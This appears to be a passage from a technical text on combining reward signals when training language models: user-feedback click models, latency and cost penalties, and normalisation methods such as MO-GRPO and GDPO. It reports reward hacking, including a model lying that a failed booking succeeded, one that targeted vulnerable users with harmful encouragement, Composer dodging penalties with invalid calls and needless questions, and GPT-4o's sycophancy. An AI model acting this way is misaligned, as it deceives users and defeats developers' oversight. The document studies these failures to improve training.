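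The researchers trained the click model, P[Love], on a million examples and raised the share of loved messages among them to 10%, a hundred times the real rate, so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Given one loved and one unloved message, P[Love] scored the loved one higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions from real users. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

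The researchers then trained Llama 3 70B with three reward models. One scored helpfulness and was trained on pairs of answers ranked by expert annotators, another penalised unsafe answers, and the third was P[Love]. Each scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks, whereas the weights in the shop's formula balance several scores of one answer. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers and training reinforced the best, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 while the weight for P[Love] varied. Each of the three resulting models answered at least a million prompts from real users.

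| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The moderate model's gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 0.07 at the lower weight and by 0.25 at the higher one, although they write in their introduction that the gains came while maintaining helpfulness and safety. The percentages they give for these losses, 4% and 16%, mean little because scores from this kind of reward model have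 no natural zero.

The answers became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. At the highest weight, the model began to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and did so again after the next message. Both models trained with P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

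The problem came from the training data. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. P[Love] learned this association correctly, but a farewell doesn't make a user satisfied. Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and preferring the moderate one. They suggest that future training count P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores.

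### Four reasons against direct optimisation

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Meta, describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters for users to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained click models for several signals, including Love reactions, thumbs up, thumbs down and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. They drew a stricter conclusion, judging such models unsuitable for direct optimisation in reinforcement learning for four reasons.

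Feedback often comes late. Users tend not to react to a clarifying question but click thumbs-up on the concrete answer that follows, so the click model undervalues questions and favours wordy answers. Users also often click at the end of conversations, while exchanging thanks and good wishes, which teaches the click model to reward flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the click model can predict reactions well from the use alone, without assessing the answer. It also gives too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the latest answer.

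The first two problems directly change how answers to the same prompt rank against one another, while the other two do so less directly. All answers in a GRPO group share the same earlier conversation, so a bonus that depends only on that conversation cancels out. But a click model that relies on the conversation has learned little about the answers, so the remaining differences are mostly noise, which GRPO magnifies.

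Nie and colleagues therefore use the signals in an earlier stage of training, called rejection sampling. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, and a program ranks them and keeps the best one if its score is high enough. The chat model then learns to imitate the selected answers. The main score comes from a preference model trained on annotators' choices, and the ranking also uses the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation. Clicks can influence which existing answers the model imitates, but reinforcement learning doesn't keep searching for new answers that raise the predicted clicks. Selection can still favour flattery, but less strongly than reinforcement learning would.

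This caution came partly from an earlier failure. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor in 70.7% of cases on prompts from real users, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. In a test with real users, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a reward-model preference above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, but Nie and colleagues don't isolate how much the user signals contributed. Engagement is also a questionable goal for the shop, because a customer who keeps writing may still be waiting for a useful answer.

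Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, directly on user behaviour. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a test with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

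Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Training originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as negative. Later, Composer asked needless clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Nie and colleagues found the opposite effect in click models, which undervalued clarifying questions. Both effects came from how the reward treated a turn without a reaction.

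Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because they are trying to get something done and notice when it fails. The argument is more convincing for code than for customer support. A programmer usually finds out quickly that an edit doesn't work, but the customer with the headphones doesn't learn that Answer C was false until the shop refuses the refund.

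### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user feedback began on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't. According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

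OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment. It didn't blame the thumbs signal alone, and said the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

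A simplified example with invented numbers shows how testing changes separately can miss such a problem. Suppose the primary signal puts an honest answer 0.10 ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison by 0.04 towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.06 after any one change and by 0.02 after any two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, even though the weight of the primary signal hasn't changed. The real changes didn't all act through the reward, so their effects wouldn't simply add up as they do here.

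Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, later tested 14 models with made-up user profiles. The models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting in about 7 more cases per hundred when a matching profile was placed directly before the user's message.

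Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the reward. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

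The company has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for stopping a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider a trial phase for volunteers. In its first post, it said it would change how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

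Neither post gives the weight of the thumbs signal or of any other component. OpenAI also didn't say what the primary reward signal measured or how it converted thumbs into a reward, and it didn't report results from removing one change at a time. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. The case is good evidence that changes that look harmless individually can be harmful together, but it doesn't show what weight would be safe.

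### Simulated users and real ones

Several months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described training Llama 3 8B on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the assistant tried to make a booking, but the tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool's output, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or steal.

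When only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It gave those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Adding safety data to the training mix, even as 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the public tests. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. With this filtering, the model in the booking scenario stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

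The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit vulnerable users if their messages reveal their vulnerability, but it can't show how common such users are. No one appears to have directly replicated it with real users, which would be ethically difficult. Williams and colleagues do cite a study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

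Thumbs ratings from real users support this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as ones in which the assistant confirmed a persecution theory. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion had above-average thumbs-up rates. A reward based on thumbs ratings could therefore favour some of the worst conversations, although the finding covers only users who chose to give feedback and doesn't show that training on their ratings caused the behaviour.

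Bhattacharjee and colleagues give some reason to doubt that people generally reward flattery. In three collections of human choices between answers, they measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Much of this preference is reasonable, since an answer should agree with a user who is right.

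The exceptions matter more when feedback is used as a reward. When users made invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, whose voters most resemble people clicking thumbs. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by choosing whom to ask and by separately checking cases where the user is wrong. They have much less control over who responds when the feedback comes from clicks in live traffic.

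### What only users can report

Users also know things that no other component measures, such as what they meant to ask and whether the answer worked. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested the value of written comments. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. Other models then tried to improve the answers, with and without a comment about the error. The comment raised the share of errors repaired from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small Qwen3-8B.

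A stronger model then judged the revisions. When Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with feedback, the judge preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. User comments can therefore supply information that an LLM judge in the same composite would often miss. Comments from real conversations also raised repair rates from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable because the automatic check of whether a problem had been solved agreed poorly with human labels (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors).

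A comment that identifies the error contains far more information than a thumbs-down, and the model that planted the errors also wrote the comments on them. Training on ordinary users' comments has worked less consistently. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that earlier studies understated the benefit because LLM judges failed to recognise corrected answers.

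Recommendation systems can also make better use of user feedback by relying less on predicted reactions. The video app Kuaishou previously trained its recommendation system with only a learned reward model, which the system could exploit. The OneRec Team's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes adding viewers' actual behaviour to the training, with a correction for video length because longer videos collect more watch time regardless of quality. The new version, which also had a different architecture, increased time spent in the app by 0.5% to 0.7%.

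The shop could similarly record what happens after the chat, such as whether the customer writes again about the same headphones or an employee has to correct the assistant. These outcomes would count against Answer C, which an immediate thumbs-up would reward. But they would be harder to use for scoring new answers. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict than a heart on a single message.

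## Latency and cost penalties

Latency has the smallest weight in the shop's formula, 0.10, but without it Answer A would rank first. Developers penalize latency because the other components can give a model no reason to stop working. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) rewarded a model for making all the tool calls that a chemistry question required and did not penalize extra ones. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the model made 18.33, half of them repeats. In 97% of cases it used up its budget without answering.

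Models also make unnecessary tool calls without such a reward. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of long tasks that require several tools. They judged that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. An unnecessary call takes time itself and adds to the processing at every later turn, because its result stays in the prompt.

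### Seconds, tokens, calls and money

Response time matters to users, but it is a noisy measure for training. *SquidAgent* (2026) lists server load, batching, throttling, retries and slow tools as causes of variation. The same answer might take three seconds on one attempt and six on the next, and a penalty based on seconds would reinforce the attempt that happened to be faster. With a fixed model and settings, output tokens appear at a roughly stable rate, so developers often count tokens or tool calls instead. Both counts are also easy to convert into money, since providers charge by the token and many tools charge per call.

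Token counts don't include the time that tools take to run. *Timely Machine* (2026) argues that token budgets are insufficient when tool latency is unpredictable, which matters for RAG because every search is a tool call. *Avalon-M1* (2026) converts tokens to time by assuming rates of 15,000 prompt tokens per second and 50 output tokens per second, then adds the measured running time of the tools. At these rates, reading 3,000 tokens of passages takes 0.2 seconds and writing a 200-token answer takes 4 seconds.

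Token and call counts don't show whether a model ran two searches at once or one after the other. MiniMax's *Forge* says the Chinese AI company therefore bases a reward on relative completion time, to encourage its agents to work in parallel. Cursor penalizes a weighted mix of tokens, tool calls and turns, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says its model learned to make several calls in parallel.

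### Four forms of penalty

Suppose the shop's latency scale runs from 0 to 10 seconds, so that Answers A, B and C took 6, 2 and 3 seconds. The average latency over the training batch, which includes rollouts for many other questions, is 5 seconds. The table shows what four kinds of penalty would add to each answer's reward, and which answer would then have the highest total.

| Form | Formula for t seconds | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (copied) | Answer C (pleasing, wrong) | Highest total |
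|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.10 × t/10 | −0.060 | −0.020 | −0.030 | B |
| Threshold, 5 seconds free | −0.10 × max(0, t − 5)/10 | −0.010 | 0 | 0 | C |
| Relative to batch average | 0.10 × (5 − t)/10 | −0.010 | +0.030 | +0.020 | B |
| Correct answers only | −0.10 × t/10 if correct, else 0 | −0.060 | 0 | 0 | C |

The threshold comes closest to helping Answer A, which would win if the shop allowed 6 seconds without a penalty instead of 5. The batch average changes nothing in GRPO, because it raises all three rewards by the same 0.05 compared with the linear penalty. Penalizing only correct answers makes matters worse here, because only Answer A is penalized. This form is safe only if correctness adds far more to the reward than the penalty can take away.

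A threshold requires a sensible allowance, and tasks differ in how much work they need. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets the allowance from a reference solution:

penalty = −α × max(0, calls − B)/B

where α sets the strength and B is one and a half times the number of calls in the reference solution. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six. *LightSearcher* (2025) instead records the fewest calls that have produced a correct answer to the question so far in training, and reduces the reward for calls beyond that number.

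Cursor's penalty grows more slowly as the work gets longer:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x is the amount of work and k and q set the curvature. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the first 3 units of work cost 2, and so do the 7 units from 8 to 15. An unnecessary step therefore costs more on an easy request than on a long one.

### RouteRAG's two stages

Guo, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RouteRAG*, combined the last two forms in the table. Their model can search passages by similarity, follow links in a graph of facts, or do both. Graph searches are more expensive. In the first stage of training, an exact match with the reference answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. In the second, correct rollouts earn

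R = 1 + (t_avg − t)/T

where t is the rollout's total retrieval time, t_avg is the batch average and T is a constant that keeps both t/T and t_avg/T between 0 and 0.5. Wrong rollouts still earn 0. A correct answer thus earns at least 0.5 however slow it is. If the shop used this reward with T = 20 seconds, and counted the whole response time, Answer A would get 1 + (5 − 6)/20 = 0.95 and the other two nothing.

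The researchers compared each model with one trained on correctness alone for the same number of steps. The figures are averages over five question sets.

| Model | Reward | Exact match | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Correctness only | 44.7 | 55.2 | 2.51 |
| 3 billion parameters | With retrieval time | 47.0 | 55.7 | 2.43 |
| 7 billion parameters | Correctness only | 50.1 | 59.5 | 2.70 |
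| 7 billion parameters | With retrieval time | 51.9 | 60.6 | 2.25 |

The larger model made 17% fewer searches and the smaller one 3% fewer, with slightly better answers on average. But much of the larger model's average gain came from one question set, on which F1 rose from 56.8 to 64.6. On MuSiQue, F1 fell from 52.0 to 49.3. Guo and colleagues report the savings in number of searches, although the reward penalizes time. A graph search takes longer than a passage search, so fewer searches don't necessarily mean a faster answer.

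The batch average is meant to smooth out random hardware and network delays. It gives a steadier reference point but can't remove the noise from an individual rollout's time. In a group where every answer is correct, t_avg cancels and only the differences in retrieval time remain. GRPO can then magnify a brief network delay into a heavy penalty, as it does with a judge's random one-point error.

*FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding model, avoids this case. Before applying the length penalty, it discards groups in which all attempts got the same task reward. In the remaining groups, a successful attempt with n tokens gets a reward of 1 up to an allowance of N tokens and 1 − α ln(n/N) beyond it. Each doubling of length beyond the allowance therefore lowers the reward by the same amount.

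### What a second is worth

Any set of weights implies an exchange rate between components. With a weight of 0.10 on a latency term scaled to 10 seconds, each extra second lowers the reward by 0.01. A gain of 0.16 in faithfulness, at a weight of 0.25, raises the reward by 0.04, so four extra seconds cancel it out.

Suppose a patient asks an assistant with this reward whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets. The assistant has drafted an answer with one unsupported claim, a warning about his kidneys, and finding a source for it would take four seconds. If the answer contains six claims, the search raises faithfulness by 1/6, which adds 0.042 to the reward and just outweighs the latency penalty. If it contains seven, the search adds only 0.036 and the total reward falls. The patient would wait much longer than four seconds for an answer he could rely on, and so would a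 tenant who needs to know the deadline for appealing an eviction. Neither would think the value of checking a claim depends on how many other claims are in the answer.

There are still reasons to penalize slow answers. They use computing capacity that other users need, and some people give up waiting. But a medical question makes mistakes more harmful without making these problems worse. A single penalty per second is therefore hard to defend in a system that handles both order tracking and drug interactions. The shop could set a separate penalty for each type of question, or apply none until the delay becomes a real inconvenience.

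*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) expresses the exchange rate as a stopping rule. If accuracy depends on the length L of the model's reasoning and each token costs λ, the reward is Acc(L) − λL. The best length is the one at which

dAcc/dL = λ

so the model should stop when another token is expected to add less accuracy than it costs. If accuracy is still rising slowly at that point, the penalty sacrifices the rest of the gain. If accuracy has already levelled off, the penalty removes only waste.

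An evaluation measure can also set an exchange rate between success and calls. Ye and colleagues summarise a model by its success rate times (1 − average calls/20). For one of their models, saving one call raises this score as much as gaining about 2.4 percentage points of success. On one question set, a competing method scored higher than the untrained model (0.627 against 0.544) even though its success rate was lower (70.6% against 75.8%). Ye and colleagues therefore base their main conclusions on success and calls separately.

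### OpenJarvis and its four terms

OpenJarvis, a system for running personal assistants on a user's own computer, charges for energy and money as well as time. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenJarvis*, give the reward it uses when it trains a model:

R = 0.5 accuracy − 0.1 energy − 0.1 latency − 0.3 cost

The formula standardises the last three terms by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Without this step, it would add joules, seconds and dollars. According to OpenJarvis' *composite_reward* documentation, standardisation keeps rewards comparable across benchmarks and hardware.

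An answer one standard deviation slower than average loses 0.1, a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. But long answers tend to use more time, energy and money together, and an answer one standard deviation above average on all three loses 0.5. This cancels the reward for correctness, so a correct answer with that penalty only ties with a wrong answer that is average on all three. The system counts only API charges and tool fees as cost. If a local model uses no paid tools, every answer costs zero dollars, and the cost penalty, which has the largest weight of the three, is the same for all of them.

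Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the weights as defaults and didn't search for the best values. They tested other weights on a programming benchmark, where their full system had raised accuracy from 48.5% to 83.0% with the defaults. Dropping the latency penalty gave 83.6%, and tripling it gave 80.9%. Rewarding accuracy alone gave 85.4%, the best result of the ten settings. The researchers call the 2.4 points lost with the defaults a deliberate trade for lower energy use, latency and cost. However, the comparison lists only accuracy, so a developer can't tell how many seconds or joules the defaults saved. The differences are also small, given that each result averages five runs that varied by one to two points.

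Besides using the reward, OpenJarvis tests each change on held-out tasks before a newly trained model goes into use. It accepts the change only if performance improves on the type of task the change was meant to fix and drops by no more than one percentage point on any other type.

### Cutting waste and cutting needed work

Several penalties have reduced work without reducing accuracy. The reward used by Ye and colleagues multiplies the value of an answer by an efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5. A correct answer has a value of 1, and a failed one gets partial credit too small for its reward to exceed that of any correct answer. The factor depends on how many calls the model made relative to a budget fixed for each task before training. Missing evidence also counts toward the budget, so a model can't improve its factor by not searching. A tag in the prompt selects low or high effort, and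 training penalizes each call more at low effort. The table gives success rates and average calls on GAIA.

| Parameters | Untrained | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

In the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, over half the saving came from attempts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls, almost all of which had ended in wrong answers. The same model's success rate fell on simpler questions, most of which require only two steps and leave little to cut. On one set it fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort. Telling the untrained model its budget didn't work. On GAIA, its success rate dropped to 35.4% and it made slightly more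 calls.

The effect of an earlier penalty, OTC, varies with the setting. OTC compares each rollout with the shortest correct one in its group, so the standard gets stricter as the model makes fewer calls. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims, adding OTC's efficiency term cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per question, halved response length and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points. *AdaTIR* (2026) found that OTC reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, while its own penalty, which accounts for difficulty, cut calls by 44% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points on one competition set. When Ye and colleagues trained their largest model with OTC, it almost stopped using tools, making only 0.01 calls per rollout.

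A penalty can even improve accuracy by offsetting a fault in another part of the reward. *Synthesize and Reward* also rewards recall of the correct tool calls, which encourages extra calls. Removing its efficiency penalty lowered results by about 9 points. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in videos, and it learned to list as many words as possible because wrong guesses reduced its reward only slightly. Each of three length penalties stopped this but lowered the score from 68.4 to between 67.6 and 68.1.

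NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) disputes the idea that written reasoning loses accuracy because length penalties are too simple. Its method cuts responses off at a fixed length and changes other parts of the training algorithm. This shortened output by over 70% and achieved higher accuracy than earlier methods.

Brevity is desirable only if the model has done enough work. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a brief response may come from a model that found the request easy or from one that guessed. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tested a reward that multiplies the score by 0.9 if the model uses any tool. The first search lowers the score by 10% and further searches don't lower it again, so the model can avoid the penalty only by not searching at all. The resulting "tool-shy" model searched too little on hard questions.

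*SAAS* (2026) penalizes searches only when the answer is fully correct and the question doesn't require a search. Short-RL, a method described in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), can switch off its length penalty whenever accuracy in the batch drops. *LexiHorizon* (2026) instead adds a bonus for each search, up to 30 searches, in proportion to the quality of the answer, because its agent often has to try several wordings before it finds the evidence.

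Developers can also control latency after training, when they know how busy the servers are. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson and Xie, 2026), the system generates a first batch of answers and times it. If the best answer scores poorly, the system generates more, but it accepts a lower score when the first batch was slow.

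## How normalisation changes the stated weights

The shop gives the LLM judge a weight of 0.35 and latency a weight of 0.10, yet latency determined which of the three support answers ranked first. The stated weight, the one in the formula, multiplies a component's score, but GRPO updates depend only on differences between scores in the same group. If the judge scores every answer between 0.79 and 0.81, its term varies by at most 0.35 × 0.02 = 0.007. Response times between 2 and 6 seconds change the latency term by 0.04, almost six times as much. Even if the shop doubled the judge's weight, the judge's term would still vary much less than the latency term. A component's effective weight is its actual influence on the updates, and it is close to zero for a judge that gives nearly every answer a similar high score.

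Composite indices have the same problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, examined six, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They compared each variable's stated weight with the share of the index's variation that it accounted for, and the two often differed widely. In many cases, because the variables were correlated, no set of non-negative weights would have produced the stated importance.

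### Spread and correlation

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out the corresponding formula for GRPO. In a very large group, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

correlation = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation after weighting, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. If the components are uncorrelated, this is simply σᵢ/σ. Two such components with standard deviations of 1 and 5 give a total with a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The first then has a correlation of 0.20 with the advantage and the second 0.98. Switching off GRPO's division doesn't change this, because the division rescales the whole total and leaves the proportions within it alone.

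For the three support answers, the figures are:

| Component | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Correlation with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.35 | 0.094 | 0.033 | −0.62 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.051 | +0.14 |
| Context recall | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Predicted thumbs-up | 0.15 | 0.189 | 0.028 | +0.37 |
| Latency | −0.10 | 0.170 | −0.017 | −1.00 |

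Faithfulness varies twice as much as the judge's score, so it moves the reward more despite its smaller weight. But the two scores tend to move in opposite directions across these answers and largely cancel out, so latency determines the ranking. The reward tends to be higher for answers that the judge rates lower. With only three answers, the correlations are extreme, and a larger group would usually give weaker ones.

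*Two is better than one* (2026) reports that in training with two rewards, the one with the higher variance dominated when the researchers added the rewards and then normalised the sum. Normalising each reward separately gave better results, most clearly on a set of school mathematics problems.

### A translator that stopped translating

A score can have high variance without being informative. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice between 50 options, scored by three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards.

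They then trained three models with about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned score for translation accuracy, and the other was jReadability, which measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. In the training run they plotted, readability varied more between translations than accuracy did. GRPO raised readability, but accuracy fell. In the extreme case, Llama began to answer in English, because a text without any Japanese contains no difficult Japanese words.

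Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each component before adding:

advantage of rollout i = Σₖ (rₖᵢ − mean of component k in the group) / standard deviation of component k in the group

Every component that varies now has a standard deviation of 1, so multiplying a reward by 100 no longer changes the advantage. If there are K uncorrelated components, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two components.

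Each cell below gives the accuracy and readability scores. For trained models, it also gives the win rate against the untrained version, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.90, 35.6% | 0.66, 0.69, 68.8% |
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.86, 66.0% | 0.69, 0.76, 76.8% |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.74, 53.0% | 0.67, 0.67, 88.8% |

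MO-GRPO won more comparisons than GRPO for every model. But Qwen's 88.8% win rate is hard to explain from the two scores, since they barely changed. The results for translation into Chinese are easier to interpret. Llama produced 14.7% of its outputs in the wrong language before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

Simpler repairs also worked. With a large penalty for non-Chinese text, GRPO's share of such outputs dropped to 1.2% and its win rate reached 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. In the Japanese task, rescaling each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured on older data, also stopped the hacking. The shop could do the same by measuring each component's spread before training, although the measurements would become outdated as the policy changed.

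Giving rewards equal influence can also mean that training barely changes the model. In a test of general instruction following, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for staying near a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the best outcome when two equally important rewards conflict.

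### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA arrived at nearly the same method from a different problem. *GDPO* considers two answers to one question, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. Suppose the first answer earns neither reward. If the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1), and if it earns both, they are (0, 2). The second case should give a stronger signal, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which doubles along with the gap between the totals, so both cases give advantages of (−0.71, +0.71).

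GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, first computes a separate advantage for each reward. In the first case only one reward differs between the answers, so the sum is again (−0.71, +0.71). In the second case both differ, and the sum is (−1.41, +1.41). With stated weights, the sum is

w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ

where Aₖ is the advantage computed from component k alone. GDPO then subtracts the average of these sums over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation, so that the advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this last step, some runs failed to learn.

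Separate normalisation doesn't preserve every distinction. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages here. The advantages for each reward are nonzero, but with equal weights they cancel when added together.

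The table gives the main results. The tool-calling task rewarded correct calls and correct format. The mathematics task rewarded correct answers and staying within 4,000 tokens. AIME is a set of difficult competition problems.

| Test and measures | Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling: accuracy, correct format | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.9%, 4.7% | 30.2%, 76.3% | 32.8%, 80.7% |
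| Tool calling: accuracy, correct format | Qwen2.5 3B | 31.9%, 58.4% | 39.2%, 81.6% | 40.9%, 82.2% |
| AIME: accuracy, answers over the limit | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| AIME: accuracy, answers over the limit | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| AIME: accuracy, answers over the limit | Qwen3 4B | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

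The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs, so the advantage of about two points is probably real. It may come largely from the rewards' different ranges, since the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When the researchers instead switched off GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the smaller model learned to make correct calls but never used the correct format.

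In mathematics, the smallest model did better with GDPO on all five question sets. For the other two models, GDPO led clearly only on AIME, and differences on the remaining four sets were below one point in either direction. All three models ended below their untrained accuracy on AIME whichever algorithm trained them, so GDPO reduced the accuracy lost to the length limit but didn't eliminate the loss.

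On four programming benchmarks, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 3 percentage points. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two algorithms passed about the same share, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and, on every benchmark, fewer overlong answers.

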